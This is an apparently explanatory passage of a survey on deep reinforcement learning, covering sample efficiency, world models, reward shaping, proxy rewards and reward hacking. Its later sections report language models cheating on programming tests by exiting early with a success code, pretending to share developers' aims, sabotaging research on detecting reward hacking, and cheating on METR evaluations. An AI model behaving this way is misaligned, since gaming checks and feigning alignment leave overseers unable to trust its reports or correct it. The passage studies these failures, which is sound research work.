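These changes still have limits. Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF's network by another factor of five, from 39 million to about 210 million parameters, and changed nothing else. The interquartile mean fell from 84% to 72%. They then divided a similar number of parameters among five separate networks, each with its own replay buffer, and averaged their value estimates. Errors that the networks don't share partly cancel out in the average, and the interquartile mean rose to 96%.

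To save computation, all of these runs used a replay ratio of 2, so even the best scored below BBF's published 104.5%. The five networks also took about eight times as much computing time as a single BBF agent. Each network computes its targets from the estimates of all five, which takes 25 evaluations where BBF needs one. The ensemble beat BBF on only 15 of the 26 games.

For simulated robots, the most successful approach has been to keep the numbers inside the network within a narrow range. BRO and SimBa, both from 2024, do this for agents that observe joint positions and velocities directly, by combining larger networks with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. The BRO paper reports near-optimal policies for simulated dogs and humanoids, which earlier methods that don't learn a model of their environment had failed to control.

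Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, adapted the approach to agents that learn from camera images. They explain why normalisation alone isn't enough. If the weights W of a layer grow by a factor c, the normalised output stays the same, but the gradient shrinks:

$$\operatorname{Norm}(cWx) = \operatorname{Norm}(Wx), \qquad \nabla_W \operatorname{Norm}(cWx) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla_W \operatorname{Norm}(Wx)$$

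Weights tend to grow during training. Doubling them halves the gradient, so eventually the network almost stops learning. V-Simba therefore penalises large weights. It also rescales rewards and trains the critic to predict a probability distribution over returns, so that an unusually large reward can't cause a very large update.

Kim and colleagues tested V-Simba with the same settings on 29 tasks, and it matched or beat more complicated methods. It was the only method that learned to use a simulated hammer within a million steps when rewarded only for success. It is also slightly faster than DrQ-v2, the standard design it replaces, because it shrinks the image early on. A million steps take 4.8 hours instead of 5.4.

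It is less clear which parts of V-Simba matter most. Removing either the normalisation or the weight penalty lowered the average score from 0.549 to 0.492, but each figure is uncertain by 0.06 to 0.08. Learning from images is still much harder than learning from joint positions. On the three humanoid tasks, where a perfect score is 1,000, no method in the comparison scored more than about 10 after a million steps.

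### Practising in a learned model

An agent can also use its experience to learn a model of the environment, often called a world model, which predicts the next state and reward for each action. The agent can then try actions in the model without using any more real experience. The idea is much older than deep learning. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, reports that an algorithm called Dyna learned the best route through a maze in 62,000 steps, while Q-learning needed 531,000. But Dyna made 3,055,000 updates, nearly six times as many as Q-learning.

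DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, works in a similar way with neural networks. It compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and learns how they change after each action, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel. It then trains its actor and critic on 15-step sequences that it generates from states in its replay buffer. As the policy changes, DreamerV3 can generate new sequences that match it, which a fixed buffer of old experience can't provide.

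TD-MPC2 uses its model to plan while it acts. At each step it scores many short sequences of actions by adding up the rewards the model predicts for each one, plus a value estimate of the rewards that would come after the sequence ends. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the next state.

EfficientZero also plans, but it searches through a tree of possible actions, much as a chess program does. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to continuous actions, where a search can't list every option. The agent samples some actions from its current policy and some from a more spread-out version of it, then searches for the best of them. Each search chooses an action and also gives the policy a training example to imitate. Wang and colleagues report better results than DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks when limited to between 50,000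 and 200,000 steps.

The weakness of all these methods is that the model can be wrong, and small errors add up over an imagined sequence. If each predicted step is right 98% of the time, for example, a 15-step sequence is entirely right only 74% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that DreamerV3's 15 steps may already be too many.

Training and planning also tend to exploit the model's errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that jumping into a wall earns points. A policy trained in the model will learn to jump into walls, because nothing in its imagined experience contradicts the prediction. Real experience eventually corrects the model, but until then extra imagined practice makes the policy worse. Planning a few steps ahead limits the damage, but the agent then relies more on its value estimate, which can be wrong in the same way. In *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024), Barkley and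 Fridovich-Keil argue that Dyna-style methods, which train on imagined experience, have limitations outside the benchmarks that made them popular.

A model can be useful even if the agent never practises in it. When an agent learns from an old episode, the rewards partly reflect choices that its current policy would no longer make. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this by splitting the return of an episode into three parts:

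$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = V^\pi(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t \big(A_t + B_t\big)$$

A is the advantage of each action, and B measures how much better or worse the environment's response was than expected. If an old policy wasted a move, A is negative for that move, and the agent can subtract its effect when it estimates the value of the starting state. Estimating B requires a small model of what the environment might do. Across 47 Atari games, the resulting agent matched Rainbow's performance using 20 million frames instead of 200 million, and a larger version was more sample-efficient than DreamerV3. Pan and Schölkopf left out games that are especially hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

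Learned models often take a lot of computation. Schwarzer and colleagues report that each IRIS run used half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a week. EfficientZero took 8.5 hours but needed four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores. BBF reached a similar score to EfficientZero in ten hours on half an A100 and one processor core, so a learned model isn't the only way to reach human-level averages on Atari 100k.

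### Rankings depend on the amount of data

The agent that learns the most from two hours of play may not be the best one after five weeks. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper at the AI conference AAAI, argues that much of the research on Atari 100k overlooked this. Researchers compared their new agents with the algorithms that did best after 200 million frames, assuming these would also be the strongest competitors at 100,000 steps.

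Korkmaz explains the problem with a result about simpler, linear value estimates. The regret of an algorithm is the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best possible policy. Leaving out constants and the length of an episode, it grows roughly as

$$\text{Regret}(K) \approx d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K$$

where d is the number of features the estimate uses and I measures the error that remains however much data there is. The first term is the cost of learning d weights, and the second is the cost of having a model that is too simple. Take a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the small model has a regret of about 4,200 and the large one 10,100. After a million episodes, the figures are about 326,000 and 110,000, so the large model is now well ahead.

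Korkmaz trained seven Q-learning algorithms published from 2015 to 2018 with each amount of data. Three of them (C51, QRDQN and IQN) predict a whole distribution of possible returns, which helps when data is plentiful. At 100,000 steps, their median scores were between 5% and 9%. The dueling network, a simpler design from 2016 that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, reached 23%.

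Researchers rarely included the dueling network in their comparisons, which made some later progress look larger than it was. One version of DrQ builds on the dueling network, and its claimed improvement over DER was 82%. Korkmaz found that this version improves on the plain dueling network by only 11%, and that a later reimplementation of DrQ scores below the plain network.

These results don't overturn everything researchers have learned from Atari 100k. The dueling network had the best median score, but two other algorithms had slightly better means. Korkmaz didn't run EfficientZero or BBF, whose scores are several times higher than any in the study. The mathematical result is for linear estimates, so it shows that rankings may reverse, but not that they will in a deep network.

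Schwarzer and colleagues kept training three newer agents for up to a million steps. SR-SPR's lead over SPR disappeared, which supports Korkmaz's warning. BBF stayed ahead of both, and by the end it matched Rainbow trained for 20 million steps. They also tested BBF on the 29 Atari games outside the benchmark. After 100,000 steps, it was roughly level with a DQN agent trained on 500 times as much data, both on these games and on the original 26. BBF's advantage therefore holds up better than most, but a high score at 100,000 steps mainly shows how well an agent learns from two hours of play. A new agent's lead means little unless it is also compared with simple algorithms tuned for the same number of steps.

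### Starting from human data

All the agents described so far start from random weights, which can make even the best of these methods impractical for a physical robot. Wang and colleagues mention a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects around using camera images. That many interactions are possible in a simulator but not on a real robot.

HIL-SERL, a system that Luo and colleagues at Berkeley described in 2024, gets round this with human help. An operator first demonstrates the task a few times by steering the robot arm. The demonstrations go into a replay buffer, so the agent has examples of success before it achieves any itself. While the robot practises, the operator takes over when it is about to fail, and these corrections also become training data. The robot can therefore spend most of its time near situations that lead to success, which it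 might never reach through random exploration. Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success on tasks such as inserting computer parts after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

The method requires a person's constant attention and equipment for steering the robot. It also assumes that a person can do the task well enough to demonstrate it. The reward still lets the robot find faster or more reliable ways to do the task than the operator demonstrated.

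Language models start with far more human data. The combination lock from the previous section shows how much this can help. An agent guessing at random gets all 20 choices right about once in a million attempts. If pretraining has raised the chance of getting each choice right from 50% to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has about a 65% chance of including both successes and failures, and GRPO can't learn anything from a group that lacks either.

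Pretraining mostly moves the need for data to an earlier stage, where text is plentiful and each token carries more information than a pass or fail. This works well for mathematics and programming because people have written down so many solutions. A new robot or an unfamiliar game may have no record of solutions to learn from. If pretraining raises the chance of a correct choice only to 60%, the agent opens the lock about once in 27,000 attempts, and almost every group of eight attempts still fails completely.

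## Why reward functions are hard to write

A sparse reward, which the agent gets only for achieving the task, matches what the designer wants. But an agent acting at random may never earn it, and one that earns it rarely needs a great deal of experience to learn. Designers are therefore tempted to add rewards for apparent progress. These shaped rewards give the agent something to learn from straight away, but it may collect the most reward by doing something that has little to do with the task.

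Atari games avoid this difficulty because they already have a score. The MuJoCo tasks avoid much of it too, as Irpan points out, because the simulator provides the position of every object. In Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target, the reward depends on the distance between the arm's tip and the target, with a small penalty for effort. A real robot would need sensors accurate enough to measure that distance, and for many tasks it is hard to say what to measure.

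### When the wrong behaviour pays more

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is learning to race. Finishing takes 100 steps and is worth 10. Power-ups are worth 1 each, and in one part of the course a new one appears every 5 steps. Finishing and circling for power-ups are worth, respectively,

$$10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.99^{5k} = \frac{0.99^5}{1-0.99^5} \approx 19$$

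The agent gets more reward by circling forever than by finishing. The designer would have to raise the reward for finishing to about 53 to make the two equal. Planning further ahead makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.999, finishing is worth 9 and circling is worth 199.

In 2016, OpenAI described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players. A reward of 1 for finishing within a time limit would rule this out, but an untrained agent would seldom earn it.

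Penalties can cause the opposite problem. Designers often charge the agent for each step to encourage speed. If every step costs 1 and the goal is still worth 10 after 100 steps, reaching it is worth

$$10 \times 0.99^{100} - \sum_{t=0}^{99} 0.99^t \approx 3.7 - 63.4 = -59.7$$

An agent that can end the episode on its first step, perhaps by driving off a cliff, loses only 1 point. Reaching the goal would earn a higher total reward only if the goal were worth more than 170. Irpan heard of a similar case from a coworker, whose agent was learning to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, while staying mostly brought negative rewards, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible.

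The same problem arises for language models that write machine-learning code. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, reward each script for its score r minus a charge for its running time δ:

$$\tilde r = r - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

The rate ρ̂ is an estimate of the score per second of the best earlier scripts. If it is 0.01, a script that scores 0.8 after 100 seconds gets a reward of 0.8 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.2. A script that crashes on its first line scores 0 but takes almost no time, so its reward is about 0, which is higher than the working script's. Tian and Yang therefore calculate every failed script's reward as if it had run for the full time limit, then subtract another 10.

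Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing. In 2017 Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. Tipping the block over also raises that face, and one policy learned to do this instead. The same year, Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce trained a model to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. Reinforcement learning produced the highest ROUGE score of any of their models, but one of its summaries contained fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races," and they chose a different model.

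Correcting a reward after each failure can take a long time. In another of Irpan's second-hand stories, a researcher rewarded a simulated robot hand for driving a nail into a hole, and the hand punched the nail without using the hammer. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan thinks such hacks are less common than agents that get stuck on poor behaviour under a good reward.

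### Shaping without changing the goal

In the 1990s Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, earning reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for every step from s to s′

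$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back. Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Adding up the shaping rewards along a path cancels every potential between the first and last, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Without discounting, a loop starts and ends at the same potential, so it earns no shaping reward. With discounting, if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, and the best policies stay the best. This property is called policy invariance.

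Suppose the goal is ten steps away and the potential is minus the distance to it. With γ at 0.99, a step towards the goal gives a shaping reward of 1.09, standing still gives 0.10 and a step away gives −0.89, so the agent gets useful feedback on its first step. But an agent that walks straight to the goal collects the same discounted total from shaping, 10, as one that stands still forever, so only the original reward distinguishes them.

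This guarantee covers only which policy is best, not whether training will find it. A bad potential can make learning slower. In a maze, for example, a potential based on straight-line distance to the exit rewards the agent for walking into dead ends. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, but an agent that already had this function would have little left to learn. Shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward, so if circling for power-ups was the best way to score before shaping, it still is afterward.

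The method also requires the designer to keep the true reward separate from the hints, which researchers often fail to do. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained simulated or real vehicles by reinforcement learning. They judged that 13 used shaped rewards, for instance to keep the car near the centre of its lane or to discourage lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The team studied ten of the papers in detail, eight of which used shaped rewards. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

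### What specialists get wrong

Knox and colleagues also used the driving rewards to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the car that crashed a higher return.

This can easily happen when a designer pays for progress. Suppose a full trip earns 100, spread evenly along the route, and a crash costs 20. Crashing halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 60 puts the two in the right order, since the crash now earns −10. But if p is the share of trips that succeed, driving is better than staying parked whenever

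$$100\,p - 10\,(1-p) > 0$$

This is true for any p above 1/11, so the reward still favours a driver who crashes on nine trips out of ten. The penalty would have to be about 10 million to require 100,000 safe trips for each crash.

None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious reward, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a driver does. Their estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply, but the difference is far too large for these caveats to explain.

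A designer may keep the penalty for crashing low because an agent that still crashes on almost every trip will respond to a huge penalty by learning never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or choosing the right penalty at the outset and phasing it in as the agent improves. The low penalty is then temporary, and the final reward still describes the driving that people want.

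Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. The teams trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines this practice. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, to write a reward for a very small task.

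The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Participants chose only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, describes the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants shaped their rewards.

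Just over half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems sensible, because the 0.3 accumulates at every step, while a trip to the food risks the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty.

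Such mistakes can be hard to spot by testing. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions worked, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only with adjacent corners could reasonably conclude that a flawed reward function was correct.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can work with one algorithm and fail with another. They trained a simple Q-learning agent on each of 5,196 rewards, using different discount factors and learning rates. Changing either setting almost completely changed how the rewards ranked, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean the same order). In ten runs with deep networks, one reward led to an average total of 232,055 steps without hunger with a version of DQN, but only 107 with an actor-critic method.

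The participants had this problem too. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This count may overstate the problem, because a participant could have had good reasons to choose a reward that suited a different algorithm. The study also covers only one toy task, and participants had just an hour. But real tasks have far more than four numbers to set, and finding out what each choice does takes much longer.

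### Letting a language model write the reward

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) gives GPT-4 the simulator's code and a description of the task. GPT-4 writes a batch of reward functions as short programs, and Eureka trains an agent with each. GPT-4 then receives a summary of the results, including how each part of the reward changed during training, and revises the best candidate. After several rounds, the rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated robot tasks tested.

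Later systems search for rewards in different ways. Auto MC-Reward writes rewards for Minecraft, R* evolves a reward's structure and tunes its parameters separately, and ORSO selects among candidate rewards during training. RF-Agent explores revisions as a tree. *ROOT* (2026) searches for rewards that produce behaviours specified by a user.

A system like Eureka has to train many agents, so it needs a fast simulator. It also needs a separate measure of success to choose between candidate rewards. That measure is easy to write for a task like running forwards, and the language model only has to find a shaped reward that helps an agent learn. A measure for driving is harder to write, and a poor one would lead the system to select a poor reward. The search could also overfit the reward to the algorithm that trains the agents, as the participants in Booth and colleagues' study did, because each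 candidate's score depends on that algorithm.

Designers can check some of this before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, which makes the comparison between parked and crashed cars more systematic. The metric works only if the person's stated preferences are accurate, and people can rank only the behaviours they are shown or can imagine.

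### Why stronger agents can do worse

A flawed reward may work well until an agent becomes good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by writing nine flawed rewards for four environments: road traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on each flawed reward, called a proxy, and measured the agents' performance on the true reward. In the main experiments, they made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

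In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that are joining a busy road. The true reward includes keeping the average journey time short, but the agent is trained on a proxy that rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the cars on the slip road, so they never merged. Suppose there are 20 cars on the main road and one trying to join. If merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the joining car stops and the others travel at 28, the average is 26.7, so the proxy reward is higher even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

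True performance fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The type of mistake seemed to matter. Performance fell in one of the four cases where the reward gave the right quantities the wrong weights, and in three of the four where it measured the wrong quantity. The sample is small, and Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves, so we can't infer from these results how often real rewards fail. In the Atari game, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward.

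The sudden changes are worrying because a designer can't predict them by extrapolating from past results. A small agent's good behaviour may only mean that it hasn't found the loophole. Better training can also lead an agent to a loophole, even in a standard reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent that discovered how to cartwheel in HalfCheetah and went so much faster than earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

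Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy reward that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because it never gives a higher score to a set of clean rooms that is really worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic isn't safe, because it scores a clean attic (really worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (really worth 2).

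A proxy reward can safely ignore small differences in value, but not always large ones. If three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy reward of 1 per room never reverses a preference. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy still gives a higher reward for those two rooms than for the kitchen alone.

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. Most agents can also vary the probability of each action, and then safe proxies essentially disappear. The expected return of a policy is a weighted sum,

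$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

where F counts how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Because the sum is linear in F, each reward has a single direction in which return rises fastest. If the directions for two rewards differ, some small change in F raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent that can fine-tune its probabilities can make that change. The only exceptions are a reward that gives every policy the same return, which is useless for training, and a pair of rewards that rank all policies identically.

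This standard is strict because a single pair of bad policies that no agent would ever try is enough to make a proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition based on an existing policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the existing policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to analyse a repair method and describes the definition as less strict. It allows a proxy to be wrong about rare situations, but an agent can then cause harm by making those situations common.

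### Rewards learned from people

If people can't write down what they want, they may still recognise it. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. If it assigns total rewards of R₁ and R₂ to the clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

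$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The agent then trains on the reward model's output. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip without anyone writing a reward function for backflips. The same approach later became the standard way to turn language models into helpful assistants.

A reward model is also a proxy, and agents exploit it. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly rewarded this. In Pong, one of Christiano's agents learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. This happened when the team trained the reward model in advance and didn't update it as the agent's behaviour changed. An agent soon reaches situations that the early comparisons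 didn't cover, where the model's predictions may be badly wrong. Collecting new comparisons during training corrects some of these errors, but it takes people's time.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits mistakes in its reward, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward model can in principle prevent gaming, but whether this would work in practice was an open question and possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

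Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the problem for language models in 2022. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model took their place. Its judgements served as the true score, and the researchers used them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The true score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the true score with the formula

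$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the true score peaks at a distance of 4.5 and is back where it started at 12.2. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point worked much like stopping early.

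The experiment explains why developers usually limit how long they train against a reward model. It doesn't give them a stopping point, because measuring the true score with real people is expensive. The "true" score in the experiment also came from another model, so the exact curve may differ when people are the judges.

### Cheating on checkable rewards

Checkable rewards avoid some of these problems. A program that compares a number with the correct answer has no learned errors for a language model to exploit, so developers have been able to train reasoning models with such rewards for much longer than they could with a reward model. But a test checks only what its author thought of, and a model that writes and runs code may be able to change the test.

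In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. One way is to make the program exit with a success code before any tests have run. The researchers then trained the model on real tasks from Anthropic's own training process, chosen because the model could cheat on them.

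The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with fictional criminals, pretended to share its developers' aims, and sometimes tried to sabotage research on detecting reward hacking. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on some longer tasks where it acted as an agent.

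Preventing the cheating also prevented these effects, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With that instruction, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic's explanation is that the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with being the kind of system that does harmful things. The researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose vulnerable tasks, so the study shows what can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does.

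Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a trained model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026 METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could be 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. These are test results, so they don't show which training rewards encouraged the cheating, but a developer who trained a model on the same tasks without catching the cheating would be rewarding it.

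A reward can also go wrong when it combines a reliable check with other terms. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter language model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words in an answer match those in the correct one. Verma combined this in a weighted sum with a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

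By step 1,000 of training, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of test answers that matched exactly had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The model was earning reward for appearing to research carefully, without finding more answers. At step 1,302, training collapsed and the model's answers grew far too long. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent a second collapse at step 1,416.

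Verma's repair was to make the extra terms count only to the extent that the answer is correct:

$$\text{reward} = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times \text{extras}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The new formula multiplies the extras by 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose thorough searching gives the model a 30% chance of a perfect answer but earns only 0.1 in extras, while a well-presented guess is always wrong but earns 0.5 in extras. Under the weighted sum, searching earns 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 on average, and guessing earns 0.5. Under the new formula, searching earns 0.32 on average, and guessing earns nothing.

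The advantage of a smooth factor over an all-or-nothing one is probably that partly correct answers earn partial credit. Verma argues that it helps by keeping the reward differentiable, but that can't be the reason, since a policy gradient method never differentiates the reward. As a side effect, the formula removes penalties as well as bonuses from wrong answers, so a model that can't answer a question isn't penalized for searching endlessly.

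The evidence that the repair works is encouraging but limited. Verma reports that the cheating stopped, and that in a later comparison the version without the correctness factor did not collapse but performed worse. F1 on its own also did badly, with the model searching excessively and training collapsing by about step 600. Early in the project, Verma compared versions on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the exact size of the fall in accuracy may not be reliable. Verma had not finished the two tests that removed the search penalties one at a time.

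The repair also depends on the model getting some answers at least partly right. If almost every answer is wrong, the extra terms almost never count, and the model is left with a sparse reward that it rarely earns. For such tasks, Verma recommends first training the model on worked examples, giving more partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

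## Why training settles on poor behaviour

An agent can behave badly even when its reward is sound. Irpan shows a HalfCheetah agent, rewarded for forward speed, that learned to move forward while lying on its back. In another failed run, the Reacher arm spins at high speed instead of touching its target. Both agents would have earned more reward by doing what the designer wanted, so these are not cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its reward.

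Irpan offers a "best guess", based on the finished behaviour, at how the cheetah learned to move on its back. Early random movements sometimes made the robot fall forward, which earned more reward than standing still, so training turned falling forward into a habit. Then one burst of force produced a backflip and slightly more reward, and backflips became a habit too. Once the robot landed on its back every time, learning to push itself along from there was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

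The agent's random initial weights happened to produce extreme outputs, so nearly every action pushed the joints as hard as possible and the arm spun. A single gentler action hardly slows a spinning arm. To find anything better, the agent would have had to choose several slowing actions in a row by chance, and in that run it never did.

In both cases the policy collects its own training data, so an early bad habit keeps it from collecting the data that would correct it. A robot that always ends up on its back gathers almost no experience of running on its feet. In supervised learning, the training data would still contain the correct answers, whatever bad habits the network had learned.

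Making a simulated cheetah run is no longer much of a challenge. SAC could do it consistently by 2022, as the resets experiments by Nikishin and colleagues showed. But the underlying problem of training settling on poor behaviour remains, and it now matters most in training language models.

### How an unlikely action stays unlikely

A small example shows how a habit protects itself. A softmax policy stores one adjustable number θ for each action and turns these numbers into probabilities:

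$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

With a single decision to make, the gradient of the expected reward J is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The bracket is the action's advantage. The factor in front is the action's current probability, which is there because the agent learns about an action only by taking it.

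If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the policy picks the better one with probability p, the gradient on the better action is 0.1 × p × (1 − p). The last column of the table shows roughly how many updates it takes before the policy picks the better action half the time, with a learning rate of 0.4 and exact gradients.

| Probability of the better action | Its advantage | Gradient | Updates to reach 50% |
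|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.009 | 170 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 0.00099 | 1,350 |
| 0.1% | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 12,700 |

When an agent picks the better action 1% of the time, that action has nearly twice the advantage that it has at 50%, but its gradient is 25 times smaller. A real agent is worse off, because it estimates the gradient from samples. If it picks the better action 0.1% of the time, 90% of its batches of 100 attempts don't contain that action.

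Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example that resembles Irpan's cheetah story. Three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses the worst one 94% of the time. If the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

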